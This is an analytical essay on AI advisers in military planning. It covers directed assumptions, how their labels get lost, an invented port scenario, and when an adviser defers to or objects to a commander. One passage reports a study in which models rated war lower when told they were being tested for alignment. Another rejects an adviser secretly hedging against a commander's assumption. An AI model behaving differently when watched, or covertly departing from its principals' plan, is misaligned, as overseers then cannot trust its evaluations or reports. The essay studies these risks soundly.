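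Revising the tasks also raised the score for keeping to the stated constraints, from 3.15 on a five-point scale with all the ambiguities in place to 4.53 with none. Ambiguity hardly affected the score for how practical the advice looked. Ozturk Birim and colleagues warn that managers may take a confident, practical tone as a sign that the advice has a factual basis. Commanders could make the same mistake with a detailed plan that rests on a guess.

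### How agreement raises confidence

A model's tendency to agree also affects its user's beliefs. Researchers at Princeton University found that a chatbot's default replies can raise people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. This can happen even if every reply is accurate, because the chatbot influences which evidence people see.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60 per cent chance (odds of 3 to 2) that a bridge is standing, and that a report suggesting it is standing is twice as likely to turn up if it is standing as if it is down. The commander asks for evidence that the bridge is standing, and the adviser supplies three such reports. If the commander treats them as a fair sample, each one doubles the odds, and together they raise them to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent.

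But the adviser searched a large file for reports that fitted the request. If the file was big enough, the adviser would have found three favourable reports whether or not the bridge was standing. Then the reports are not evidence about the bridge, and the odds should have stayed at 3 to 2. The adviser hasn't stated anything false, and may even have labelled the bridge as an assumption throughout, but the commander is still 32 percentage points more confident than the evidence justifies.

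The same thing can happen with a directed assumption when the directive guides the search. An adviser that searches for reports about "the bridge being open" will tend to find the ones that mention it being open. The commander would need to know about the unfavourable reports too, or at least how many reports the adviser looked through to find the ones it passed on.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

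All of these results come from tests, and models can respond differently when a prompt tells them that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated each scenario ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

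The added sentence cut the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, a drop of 13.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). All 20 models gave lower ratings with it. The smallest drop was 5.41 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 26.83 almost to zero.

The sentence also changed which factor most affected the ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. After adjusting for the narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found that the weight on civilian victims barely changed on average, while the weight on the chance of success fell by about a third of a standard deviation and the weight on domestic support fell by nearly as much. The analysis therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the models became more concerned about civilians.

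For planners, the change in the factors is more troubling than the lower ratings. Assumptions often affect a plan by changing its estimated chance of success. For example, assuming that the enemy's reserve will stay in the north makes an attack look easier. If a model gives less weight to the chance of success when told it is being tested, an evaluation could understate how much its advice in real use would depend on such assumptions. A headquarters might then approve the model because of cautious answers that the model wouldn't give in operations.

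The experiment can't show how large this effect would be with planning assumptions, because Chupilkin used one very direct sentence, crude high and low values, and no operational detail. He points out that the results show the models' answers depended on being told about the test, but don't establish deception. A milder cue might have less effect. It's also unclear in which direction a cue would move the results on false premises. Being told about a test might make a model quicker to challenge a false claim, or quicker to correct a user who only wanted an acknowledgement.

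Kumar and Chopra had models answer in their own words, partly because multiple-choice questions may measure a model's awareness that it is taking a benchmark. Their design reduces that risk, whereas Nguyen and Salim's questions have lettered options and look much more like an exam. Staff exercises may have the same weakness, because their documents are usually marked as exercise material. A headquarters could run the same planning task with and without the markings and compare the results.

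### What is measured and what is inferred

The experiments measure how models handle single statements of belief, false claims in civilian requests, and wrong answers attributed to an authoritative source. They show that rewording the same claim can greatly change a model's response. This finding is the best-supported link to military planning, because "assume that the bridge is standing" and "the bridge is standing" also differ in wording.

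It is reasonable to infer that a model that follows a "verified source" would follow a division order in much the same way, but none of these studies tested one. None of them gave a model a properly labelled directed assumption, asked it for a plan, and counted how often the plan stated the assumption as fact. Chupilkin's experiment is the only one about war, and it measured willingness to start one, which is a decision for political leaders rather than a staff task. The error rates are therefore a good reason to test an adviser on real planning documents, but a staff shouldn't use them to predict how often its own adviser will fail.

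## A worked example: planning on a port that may stay closed

This invented case shows how a directed assumption can come to be treated as a fact, and how that affects a commander's decision. A brigade has to relieve a garrison in an inland town by day 10 of an operation. Its tanks and fuel will come by sea, but the nearest port is closed because a sunken ship blocks the quays. The commander directs the staff to assume that the port will be usable by day 5, and an AI adviser drafts the plan and estimates its chance of success.

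### What the 85 per cent leaves out

The brigade has an 85 per cent chance of reaching the town in time if the port is usable by day 5. If it isn't, the tanks have to come by road from a port further south, and the chance falls to 25 per cent. The staff's engineers think there is a 60 per cent chance that the port will be usable. The overall estimate weights each chance of success by the chance of the condition it depends on:

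0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.51 + 0.10 = 0.61

Then divers report mines in the channel, and the engineers cut the port's chance to 30 per cent:

0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.255 + 0.175 = 0.43

The conditional estimate is still 85 per cent, because the mines don't change what the brigade could do with a working port. An adviser that reports "85 per cent" both before and after the divers' report has therefore made no arithmetical mistake. But a commander who reads that number without the condition will think the plan is as good as it was, when its overall chance of success has dropped by 18 percentage points and is now worse than even. The adviser should report 85 per cent if the port is usable, 25 per cent if it isn't, and 43 per cent overall.

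Each 10-point drop in the port's chance of opening lowers the overall estimate by six points. The overall estimate falls below 50 per cent once the port's chance is below about 42 per cent, so a commander who wants at least even odds needs to know whether the port's chance is above or below that figure.

Reporting only the 85 per cent also leaves out the value of a branch plan. Suppose that sending tank transporters to the southern port early would raise the chance of success without the nearer port from 25 to 50 per cent. When the nearer port had a 60 per cent chance of being open, this would have added 10 points to the overall estimate. At 30 per cent, it adds 17.5 points and brings the estimate back to about 61 per cent. The conditional estimate is 85 per cent with or without the transporters, so a commander who sees only that number has no reason to send them.

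Most plans rest on several assumptions. If a plan needs four, each 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Each assumption looks safe by itself, but at least one will probably fail. In practice, assumptions are seldom independent. An active enemy navy, for example, could both close the port and delay the ships. Depending on how the assumptions are related, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if no two ever failed together, to 80 per cent, if they always held or failed together. A staff that multiplies the numbers should therefore say that it has assumed independence.

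### Six places where the label can be lost

The port can lose its label at any step where somebody shortens, rewrites or passes on the plan. The sentences below are also invented.

| Step | Label lost | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | "The plan has an 85 per cent chance of success." | "The plan has an 85 per cent chance of success if the port is usable by day 5, and 43 per cent overall." |
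| Rewriting | "The port is open from day 5." | "The commander has directed us to assume that the port will be usable by day 5." |
| Reusing an earlier product | "According to Monday's logistics estimate, the port opens on day 5." | "Monday's logistics estimate assumed, at the commander's direction, that the port would be usable by day 5." |
| Passing the plan to a subordinate staff | "Your fuel will come through the port from day 6." | "Plan on fuel through the port from day 6. This is the brigade commander's assumption, so tell us if you see evidence against it." |
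| Turning the plan into an order | "Collect fuel at the port on day 6." | "Collect fuel at the port on day 6. It may still be closed. If the navy has not declared the channel clear by noon on day 4, use Branch 1." |
| Reading new reports | "The mines may cause a short delay before the port opens on day 5." | "The mines make it less likely that the port will be usable by day 5. We now put the chance at 30 per cent." |

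A model can easily drop a condition when it summarises, because the sentence still reads well without it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this on notes like those AI agents store as memory. Each of 60 claims came with a qualification, such as a warning that the claim was an unconfirmed rumour, written either as a remark in brackets or as a separate labelled field. A model then compressed the claim together with other notes. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older models, kept the qualification 30.3 per cent of the time when it had its own field and 14.4 per cent when it was in brackets. Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56.1 and 40.8 per cent of the time, respectively. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help.

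Labelled fields are therefore better, but far from safe. In some of its losses, Haiku dropped the whole claim, which is usually less misleading than keeping the claim without its qualification. When Haiku had to compress eight notes into 25 words, it stored the claim as plain fact 11 per cent of the time with a labelled field and 28 per cent with brackets. Kwon, a single independent researcher, used synthetic notes and mostly Anthropic models to score the results, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a staff's documents.

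Rewriting can change how certain a statement sounds without making it shorter, so the risk is easy to miss. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. On average, 30 to 49 per cent of outputs, depending on the model, expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, the original gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the model's version stated it as the cause. Instructions in the prompt reduced such changes but did not eliminate them. The rates are approximate because another model judged which text sounded more certain, and the human annotators who checked its judgements agreed only weakly with each other.

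A change of tense can have the same effect. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats a shift from past to present tense as a way of broadening a finding beyond its original scope. With the port, the risky shift is from "will be" to "is", a small edit if the assumption is written in Hammons's "will" style.

A model has more chances to make these changes when it reuses earlier products. In the radiology task, one Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. With the scientific findings, though, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Reuse also creates false agreement. If Wednesday's estimate takes its assumption about the port from Monday's, a reader will find two documents that agree about day 5, although both took that date from the same directive.

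When the brigade passes its plan to a battalion, the battalion's adviser may receive the fuel timetable without the directive behind it. The battalion then can't challenge the assumption, because nobody there knows the timetable depends on one. An order that follows the Marine Corps' rule leaves the assumption out, so it has to state the risk instead.

A lost label does the most harm when new reports arrive. The divers' report moved the odds of the port opening from 3:2 to 3:7, so the engineers in effect judged that such a report was three and a half times as likely if the port was going to stay closed. An adviser that takes the port's opening as certain can't make that adjustment, because no evidence can lower a probability that starts at 100 per cent. It has to interpret the mines as a "short delay". The adviser should plan on a usable port but still treat its opening as uncertain when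 reading intelligence.

Human intelligence staffs can make a similar mistake. Marshall warns that when an intelligence section judges a missile threat to be negligible, it may be relying on an unstated assumption. If so, the operations staff may need a branch plan with more missile defences.

### A register entry for the port

An assumption register gives the staff one place to check the port's status when a document leaves it unclear. The entry below uses the six measures Marshall proposed. Each is rated red (the most serious), orange, amber or green, with black for uncertain. The entry shows the port at the start of day 1, just after the divers' report.

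| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The port will be usable by day 5 |
| Status | Directed assumption, not verified |
| Who directed it | The brigade commander, in the planning guidance |
| Evidence | Divers have found mines in the channel; salvage crews can clear one quay by day 4 |
| What depends on it | Unloading tanks on day 5, fuel from day 6, the 85 per cent estimate |
| Probability | Orange (unlikely): 30 per cent, down from 60, by the engineers' estimate |
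| Criticality | Red: the plan fails without it |
| Operational risk | Red (mission failure) until Branch 1 is ready, then orange |
| Sensitivity | Red: one report halved the port's chance |
| Time window | Amber: 48 hours left to send the tank transporters |
| Knowledge gap | Orange: two of four questions answered |
| Information still needed | Can the navy clear the mines by day 5? Do the cranes work? |
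| What would show it to be false | No clear channel by noon on day 4 |
| Branch plan | Branch 1: tanks and fuel by road from the southern port |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Criticality and operational risk overlap, since a plan's failure often means the mission's failure. They are easier to separate if criticality applies to the plan as written and operational risk to the mission, which a good branch plan might still save. Marshall also uses "sensitivity" to mean both how easily new information changes the assumption and how much a change in the assumption affects the outcome. The port assumption rates high in both senses. By his rule, any valid assumption that is at least somewhat sensitive should have a branch plan, so this one clearly needs one.

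Marshall's matrix links each assumption to a decision and to the information it needs, but it has no column for who set the assumption. An AI adviser needs that column to know whether it can propose dropping the assumption or has to take its doubts to the commander.

The register has separate fields for the commander's direction and the evidence because here the two conflict. In Kwon's tests, labelled fields helped least with claims whose sources disagreed. On Sonnet, the advantage for those claims was close to zero, though there were only seven. Kwon's explanation is that a single field forces two attributions back into one clause. A model might shorten a clause like "Port usable by day 5 (commander's assumption, though divers report mines)".

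The entry also records who estimated the probability. A language model's stated confidence would be a poor substitute for the engineers' figure. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

### Assumption-based planning

After recording what it doesn't know in a register, the staff still has to decide what to do about it. Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed with the US Army, starts from an existing plan and looks for the assumptions that could break it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) distinguish "directed" assumptions from "elected" ones, their term for staff assumptions. They particularly want planners to find judgements that have "ossified into 'facts'" in an organisation's thinking.

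Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes how this can happen after a success. People forget the assumptions that made a plan work, but the assumptions survive as habits and standard procedures. If the port does open on day 5, the next plan may take an open port for granted.

The method concentrates on assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if something plausible could make it false within the period of the plan. The assumption about the port is both. The staff then defines a signpost, which is an event that clearly shows the assumption getting weaker or stronger, such as a navy announcement that the channel is clear. It also looks for shaping and hedging actions. Shaping actions, such as sending more minesweepers, make the assumption more likely to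 hold (or to fail, if that would be better). Hedging actions, such as sending tank transporters to the southern port, prepare for its failure.

Under RAND's test, the choice between acting now and waiting depends on whether there will be a warning that the assumption is failing, and whether the warning will leave enough time to act. The navy can't say whether the channel is clear until day 4, and the transporters need three days to reach the southern port. If the commander waits for the navy, the transporters will arrive on day 7, two days after the convoy should have left, and the brigade will lose its branch plan. They therefore have to set off by the end of day 2, before anyone knows whether the brigade will need them. Marshall complains that few decision support matrices note the risk of delaying a decision until the information arrives.

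RAND developed the method for Army planning up to 30 years ahead and considers it most useful near the top of an organisation. A brigade with ten days can't examine all its assumptions this thoroughly, but it could examine two or three.

### Tracing conclusions to their assumptions

Assumption-based planning identifies the assumptions that matter, but doesn't automatically keep track of every conclusion drawn from them. A truth maintenance system is a program that keeps track of these conclusions for another program, which does the reasoning. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a version that attaches to each conclusion the sets of assumptions from which it follows. De Kleer also calls this record a label. The design grew partly out of work on faulty electronic circuits, where a program assumes that every component works and uses measurements that contradict this assumption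 to find the one that doesn't.

Let P be the decision to assume that the port will be usable, and R the decision to assume that the road convoy will get through. "The tanks unload at the port on day 5" has the label {{P}}, because it depends on the port. "The brigade has fuel by day 8" has the label {{P}, {R}}, because either route would be enough. "The brigade has 40 tanks" has the label {{ }}, which means that it follows without any assumptions, because a clerk has counted the tanks. An assumption turns into a fact by mistake when somebody copies {{P}} as {{ }}.

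If the port turns out to be closed, the system marks {P} as a combination that can't be true and deletes it from every label. The conclusion about fuel stands because its label still contains {R}, but the conclusion about unloading tanks has no support left. If engineers instead inspect the port and find it usable, the statement that the port is usable no longer needs P, and its label properly becomes {{ }}. Conclusions that depended only on the port also become unconditional. The system can work out the consequences of contradictory assumptions side by side, so the staff wouldn't have to abandon one plan to examine the other.

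De Kleer separates the decision to assume something from the thing assumed. This distinction suits a directed assumption well, because the commander's decision to assume that the port will open is a fact even though the opening itself is not.

The method has limits for staff work. It can track only the inferences that the reasoning program reports to it, and a language model writing an annex doesn't report its inferences in that form. It also records which conclusions depend on which assumptions but doesn't handle probabilities, so it could show that the 85 per cent depends on the port but couldn't produce the 43 per cent. Each added assumption doubles the number of possible combinations, from 16 with four assumptions to more than a million with 20, although de Kleer's design avoids listing them all.

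### Three checks on the adviser

**The staff has the adviser plan again with the assumption reversed**, giving it the same documents but telling it to assume that the port will stay closed until after day 10. If tanks still unload there on day 5 in the new plan, the adviser has picked up the port's opening as a fact from somewhere. Anything that differs between the two plans probably depends on when the port opens and should be marked as conditional. Model output varies between runs, so the staff should produce each version several times before giving much weight to a small difference.

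This check comes from RAND's hedging step, in which planners rethink a plan as though an important assumption had failed. Army planners have used the method, and Dewar says a typical application finds at least one or two important assumptions that nobody had stated. In late 2000, for example, one manufacturer's plans assumed, without saying so, that the economic boom would continue. But these accounts come from the method's developers, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Using the reversal to check an AI adviser is still a proposal.

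The staff can check whether the plan has affected the adviser's account of the facts by asking about the port in a separate session. The staff opens a new session, gives the adviser the intelligence reports but not the plan or the directive, and asks whether the port is usable and how anyone knows. The adviser should answer that it is closed and that divers have found mines. The staff then asks the same question in the planning session. If the adviser now says the port will open on day 5 and mentions no assumption, the plan has affected its account.

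This is also a proposal. The closest evidence comes from Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, who asked models paired questions about what a user believed and what was true, but those were single questions with no plan attached. A good answer also wouldn't show that the adviser's written work is sound, since a model can describe the port correctly when asked and still leave the condition out of an annex.

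The adviser lists the register numbers of the assumptions behind each conclusion beside it, and an officer traces a sample of them back to the register. De Kleer's system records such dependencies exactly for inferences in a formal program. Doing this for staff documents written by a language model is a proposal, and its obvious weakness is that the model may list the wrong numbers. The reversed plan can help catch these errors. If a conclusion changes when the port stays closed but doesn't list the port assumption's number, the adviser has missed a dependency.

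A second model could do some of the reading. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for summaries, and one item is whether the summary presents a claim as certain when the source made it conditional. A staff could have the model check every briefing for this, provided the model also receives the register.

### How often to repeat a flag

Officers who see "assuming the port is usable" in every sentence of a 30-page annex will soon stop reading the phrase. This is a fair objection to much of the above, because an adviser that flags everything could leave the commander no better informed than one that flags nothing. Hammons advises planners not to restate facts that the commander and the planning group already know, and much the same applies to an assumption among people who are working on it together.

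One sensible rule would be to state the assumption in full at the start of a document and use its register number after that. The adviser should repeat the full assumption when the text goes to new readers, when somebody copies part of the text into another product, and when the commander is about to make a decision that depends on the assumption. An estimate should always include its condition, because people are more likely to quote a number alone than a whole paragraph.

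The adviser should also flag new evidence that could change a decision. If the port's chance of opening falls from 60 to 55 per cent, the overall estimate drops by three points, and the adviser only needs to update the register. A fall to 30 per cent takes the plan below even odds and makes the transporters urgent, so the adviser should interrupt the commander. The staff could agree on a threshold in advance, such as the 42 per cent at which the plan's odds are even. Nobody has tested this rule on a working staff, and the right threshold would depend on the commander.

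When the list of assumptions is too long, Dewar and colleagues would cut it by risk, which they define roughly as an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing. They advise planners not to do this too early, and to involve the organisation's leaders when they do. A staff that cuts this way may drop several assumptions that each look safe but are risky together. In a plan with four assumptions at 80 per cent, none may need its own flag, but the commander should still see one line covering them all: "This plan needs four things to go right, and we put the chance of all four at 41 per cent."

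## When an AI adviser may plan on an assumption it doubts

A register can keep an assumption visible, but it doesn't settle whether an AI adviser should plan on an assumption that looks wrong. In this section, an adviser "doubts" an assumption if it would describe the assumption as unproven, unlikely or false when asked about it outside the plan.

### The case for deference

Commanders answer for the risks they take. If a brigade plans on an open port and the port stays closed, the commander has to explain why the tanks never arrived, and the AI system that drafted the timetable can't be punished. An adviser that replaced the commander's assumption with its own would be choosing a risk that someone else must answer for. This is a good reason to leave the choice with the commander. It is also a reason to report serious doubts, because commanders can't fairly answer for a risk their staff kept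 from them.

Staffs also need a common basis for their plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman makes the general point in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, an essay first published in 1992 (Bratman, 1999). He argues that people have limited resources and have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, so they rely on plans that settle some questions in advance.

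Suppose five staff sections each use an AI adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10 per cent chance of replacing a given assumption from the commander with one it rates as more accurate. All five advisers will plan on the commander's assumption only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). In the other cases, the fuel may go to one port and the trucks to another, even if the replacement was closer to the truth. Five copies of the same model might all make the same replacement, but the human planners would still be using the original.

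No plan can rest on facts alone. Marshall writes that commanders who lack information can ignore the problem, wait, or decide based on assumptions. He thinks waiting is fine if the situation isn't urgent. An adviser that refused to plan until someone had proved each assumption would make the commander wait even when the situation was urgent.

### Accepting something without believing it

Planning on something you doubt isn't lying, though it can look like it. The distinction the philosophers Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen drew between accepting a statement and believing it helps explain why. Cohen, whom Soter quotes in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, defined accepting a statement as adopting a policy of using it as a premise in some or all contexts.

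Soter describes a lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent, although the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty. She chooses to accept his innocence for professional reasons, and she doesn't have to accept it outside court. She can't choose to believe he is innocent in the same way, because beliefs respond to evidence.

Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* quotes one of Bratman's own examples that is closer to staff work. A soldier writes a letter in the morning saying that he doubts he will survive the day. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will survive, since he couldn't plan otherwise. The plan isn't dishonest, and the letter records what he really expects.

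Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. A planner can suppose that a port is closed, to see what would follow, without sending any trucks. But if a staff accepts in its main plan that the port will be open, it will load ships on that basis. Doubts about a main plan's assumptions are therefore more urgent than doubts about the assumptions in a study.

Paglieri doubts that we need a separate attitude called acceptance. He thinks the soldier's beliefs and goals explain everything, since the soldier is convinced that giving in to despair would stop him doing his duty, and he wants to avoid that disgrace. Paglieri finds acceptance more useful for conditional statements, such as "if the port opens, the brigade will arrive in time." His objection isn't a problem for planners, because a plan built on a directed assumption amounts to one long conditional, which an adviser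 can sincerely assert while doubting the condition.

Cohen and Bratman wrote about people, and it isn't clear that a language model has beliefs at all. But a staff can check what the adviser reports about the port when someone asks outside the plan, and use that in place of "belief". Soter describes acceptance as a gate that keeps a belief from having its usual effects on reasoning and action. She bases this on the psychology of emotion regulation, which is evidence about human minds only, but it is still a good description of what a staff wants. The divers' report of mines should stay out of the fuel timetable, which assumes an open port, but it should appear in the intelligence summary.

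Distinguishing belief from acceptance keeps an adviser honest only if readers know which statements it merely accepts. Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, asks whether we should presume that people's statements express what they believe or what they accept. In court, everyone knows that a defence lawyer argues for the client, so her speech misleads nobody. Officers who write a plan together likewise know which of its statements are assumptions. A truck driver who receives only the line "fuel is available at the port from day 6" doesn't know this, and will reasonably take the line as somebody's belief.

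### Whether a machine should defer

People who have tried AI in planning staffs disagree about what it should do with assumptions. The three officers who described the 101st Airborne's brigade orders wrote that assumptions still needed human judgement. Their view comes closest to leaving assumptions to people, though they were describing their own tools, not proposing a rule. Weist and Kepley, writing in Small Wars Journal, see AI as a "rapid drafting and assumption-challenging tool", with the commander and staff making the decisions. Chapa and Cantu would also use AI output partly to test assumptions.

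An adviser that only attacked assumptions would be less likely to spread one as a fact, but it would also be a weaker critic. The best argument against an assumption is often what would happen to the plan if the assumption is wrong, and someone has to build the plan on it to see that. Marshall similarly suggests that a human red team explore how a plan could branch if an assumption turned out to be wrong.

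There is reason to worry more about an AI adviser's deference than an officer's, because the AI can copy one doubtful premise into a logistics annex, a movement table and four subordinate orders before any officer has questioned it. This is an inference from how fast the tools produce documents, since none of the trials measured it. Human staffs spread assumptions too. In 2003, both of the land command's plans relied on Iraqi officials to keep services running. But human staffs spread them more slowly, which leaves more time for someone to object.

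The best reply is that the same speed makes corrections faster. If every product based on the assumption lists the assumption's register number, the system can find and revise them all within minutes once the assumption fails. This works well while the products are still documents, but it doesn't help once a battalion has acted on them and driven to the port.

Fluent writing can also make a weak premise look stronger than it is. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that a staff may trust polished text too readily, and that a coherent structure may hide disagreements a human staff would have argued about. They answer that human validation, training and oversight "directly mitigate these risks", and that officers should treat AI output with the scepticism they apply to any staff recommendation. Their experiment didn't test this answer, because it didn't measure how many errors the validators caught.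 Officers also judge a colleague's recommendation partly by how hesitant the colleague sounds, and a model's draft may show no hesitation.

A better reply is that refusing to defer wouldn't solve the problem, because an adviser that substituted its own assumption would write it up just as fluently, and fewer people would know where it came from.

An officer's objection also carries weight that an AI adviser's lacks, because the officer has a command and a reputation to lose. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pentagon Withdraws Secret Documents* (2026, in Arabic) relays a Washington Post account of how the most senior US officers can write in the defence secretary's orders book that they "non-concur", explain their reservations, and still carry out the order. The heads of US forces in Europe, Latin America and the Indo-Pacific and the chief of naval operations reportedly did so over the war with Iran, warning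 that prolonged large-scale operations were unsustainable. An AI adviser has no command or reputation to lose, and anyone who can edit its instructions can stop it objecting.

A staff can partly make up for this by naming an officer who has to read the AI adviser's objections and take the serious ones to the commander. The adviser also has the advantage of having no career to protect. After McKiernan rejected his red team's warning in 2003, nobody on his staff was willing to raise the matter again. An AI adviser would raise it as often as its instructions required, although its objections would also be easy to ignore because it risks nothing by making them.

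These arguments justify closer limits on how an adviser defers to the commander, but none of them justifies silently overriding the commander. The limits should depend on what is wrong with the assumption.

### Four assumptions about the world

Doctrine doesn't sort directed assumptions by how a subordinate should handle each kind of doubt, so the answers below are a proposal.

Suppose a commander directs the staff to assume that a host government will open its airfields on the first day. Nobody can prove this, and the government may not have decided yet. The adviser should plan on it without objecting, because its only reason for doubt is that the statement is an assumption, which the commander already knows. It can still suggest someone who might be able to find out, such as the embassy.

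A commander may also deliberately set an improbable assumption. For example, the staff may have to assume that both nearby ports will stay closed for 30 days, although analysts put the chance at 5 per cent. If the assumption is for a worst-case study, the adviser should plan on it and has no reason to complain that it is unlikely. Marshall says planners might eliminate an extremely improbable assumption, but that advice suits a main plan better than a study.

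Another of Bratman's examples, also in Paglieri's paper, shows how such a study can mislead. A man who isn't sure he can afford a building project assumes that every subcontractor will charge the top of the estimated range. If he has five subcontractors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of charging that much, the chance that all five will do so is one in 100,000. His total is a cautious test of whether he can pay but a poor forecast of the bill, and Bratman notes that the man would reason differently if he were betting on the actual cost. The adviser should object if someone uses a figure from the worst-case study as a forecast in the main plan.

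The adviser should respond differently when new evidence contradicts an assumption. Suppose the commander directs the staff to assume that a bridge is standing, and a drone operator later reports that its middle span is in the river. The adviser should send the report to the commander at once, say that it undermines the assumption, and draft a plan to cross somewhere else. Meanwhile it should keep working on the main plan, because the operator may have photographed the wrong bridge and other sections are still relying on the commander's assumption.

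According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepting something involves deciding to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled, but new evidence can reopen the question. If engineers confirm the damage, the staff no longer needs the assumption to fill a gap in its knowledge. The adviser should then stop using it as a premise for the main plan. The commander can replace it with a new assumption, for example that a temporary bridge will be ready by Thursday.

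The decision is harder when the assumption removes an enemy capability, such as "the enemy's air defences will not fire on transport aircraft". NATO's doctrine rules out assumptions that remove a critical problem, which is arguably a reason for the adviser to decline to plan on it. But the commander may know about a planned strike on those defences, and the adviser's network may not be cleared to hold that information. The planners of the Iraq invasion worked under that kind of secrecy.

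The adviser should therefore plan on the assumption, but state its objection and prepare a complete alternative plan in which the air defences do fire. It should give an estimate for each plan. It should also ask who has the task of suppressing the air defences, which the commander can often answer without revealing how it will be done.

### An assumption that settles a legal question

Suppose the directive includes the assumption that everyone in the valley is hostile. The adviser should decline to use it for anything that affects whom the force may attack. Although it is worded as a guess about who lives in the valley, using it in a targeting plan would deny civilians there their legal protection.

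Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), forces must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about whether he or she is one. Under Article 50(3), a civilian population doesn't lose its civilian character because there are some fighters among them.

The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, and its Defense Department used to deny that the rule on doubt was a general legal obligation. The 2016 edition of the department's Law of War Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", as Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War* reports.

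The department reversed this position on 31 July 2023, and that version of the manual appears to be still current. Commanders and other decision-makers now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, according to the wording quoted in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of legal commentaries. The department's announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes this presumption as a legal duty. According to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the department also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. A staff that assumes everyone is hostile replaces that verification with an assumption.

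The earlier manual had warned that fighters could exploit such a presumption by mixing with civilians. A military lawyer writing in Articles of War objects that the revised manual doesn't say how certain a commander must be to overcome the presumption, and that targeting almost always involves some doubt. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also thinks the changes leave confusion about how to apply them.

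These problems are serious for a soldier watching one man whose behaviour is ambiguous. They don't support the directive about the valley, because it contains no information about anyone there. Even the 2016 manual referred to acting on "the information available", and a staff uses a planning assumption when it has no information.

The commander's authority doesn't justify the directive either. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) points out that rules of engagement, the official directives on when and against whom troops may use force, must always comply with the laws of war. A planning assumption can't have more legal force than those rules.

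The assumption would also corrupt the staff's estimates. If 400 people live in the valley and analysts think 40 of them are fighters, an attack puts up to 360 civilians at risk. Under the commander's assumption, that number falls to zero, even though nobody has left. A reader who saw only "no civilians at risk" would not know that the figure came from the directive.

The adviser can decline this premise and still plan. Paglieri describes a pedestrian in a rough neighbourhood who treats every passer-by as a possible bag snatcher but wouldn't report any of them to the police without further evidence. Similarly, the adviser can choose routes and protective equipment as though an attack could come from anyone in the valley, because those choices protect the troops without making anyone a target.

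For the targeting part, the adviser should say what it left out and why, offer a version that presumes people are civilians, and refer the question to a human legal adviser. It should also ask what the commander meant. If an enemy brigade has occupied the valley and intelligence indicates that the residents have fled, the directive should identify the brigade and cite the intelligence so that the commander and the lawyer can judge whether that information is good enough. Human Rights Watch argues that the department has weakened legal oversight by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. If so, the adviser has more reason to also put the problem in writing for the commander.

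### After the commander overrules an objection

When the commander has heard an objection and kept the assumption, the adviser should continue planning in full. The non-concur procedure is a good model because it records the dissent without stopping the work. The record should include the objection, the evidence, the commander's answer and the date. Officers can also comply and state the risk. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the heads of the Army and Air Force agreed to extend some of their units' deployments but stressed that this carried serious risks.

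An adviser that doubts a planning assumption may be tempted to hedge against it in secret, which is a mistake. If it doubts the port will open on day 5 and quietly adds two days to the fuel timetable, the plan no longer follows the commander's assumption, and nobody else knows. The artillery planners will still expect fuel on day 6. The adviser should base the timetable on the port opening on day 5 and put the two extra days in a branch plan, where others can see them.

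The adviser should keep that branch plan usable even if the commander considers it unnecessary, though a page may be enough. Doctrine doesn't settle how much to tell subordinate units. A reasonable minimum is the assumption and the evidence against it, so that they can report anything they learn. They don't need to know about the argument at headquarters.

The adviser should reopen the matter only when it has something new to report. It shouldn't send its objection to a higher headquarters on its own initiative. The officer responsible for its objections can take the matter higher if they think it should go there.

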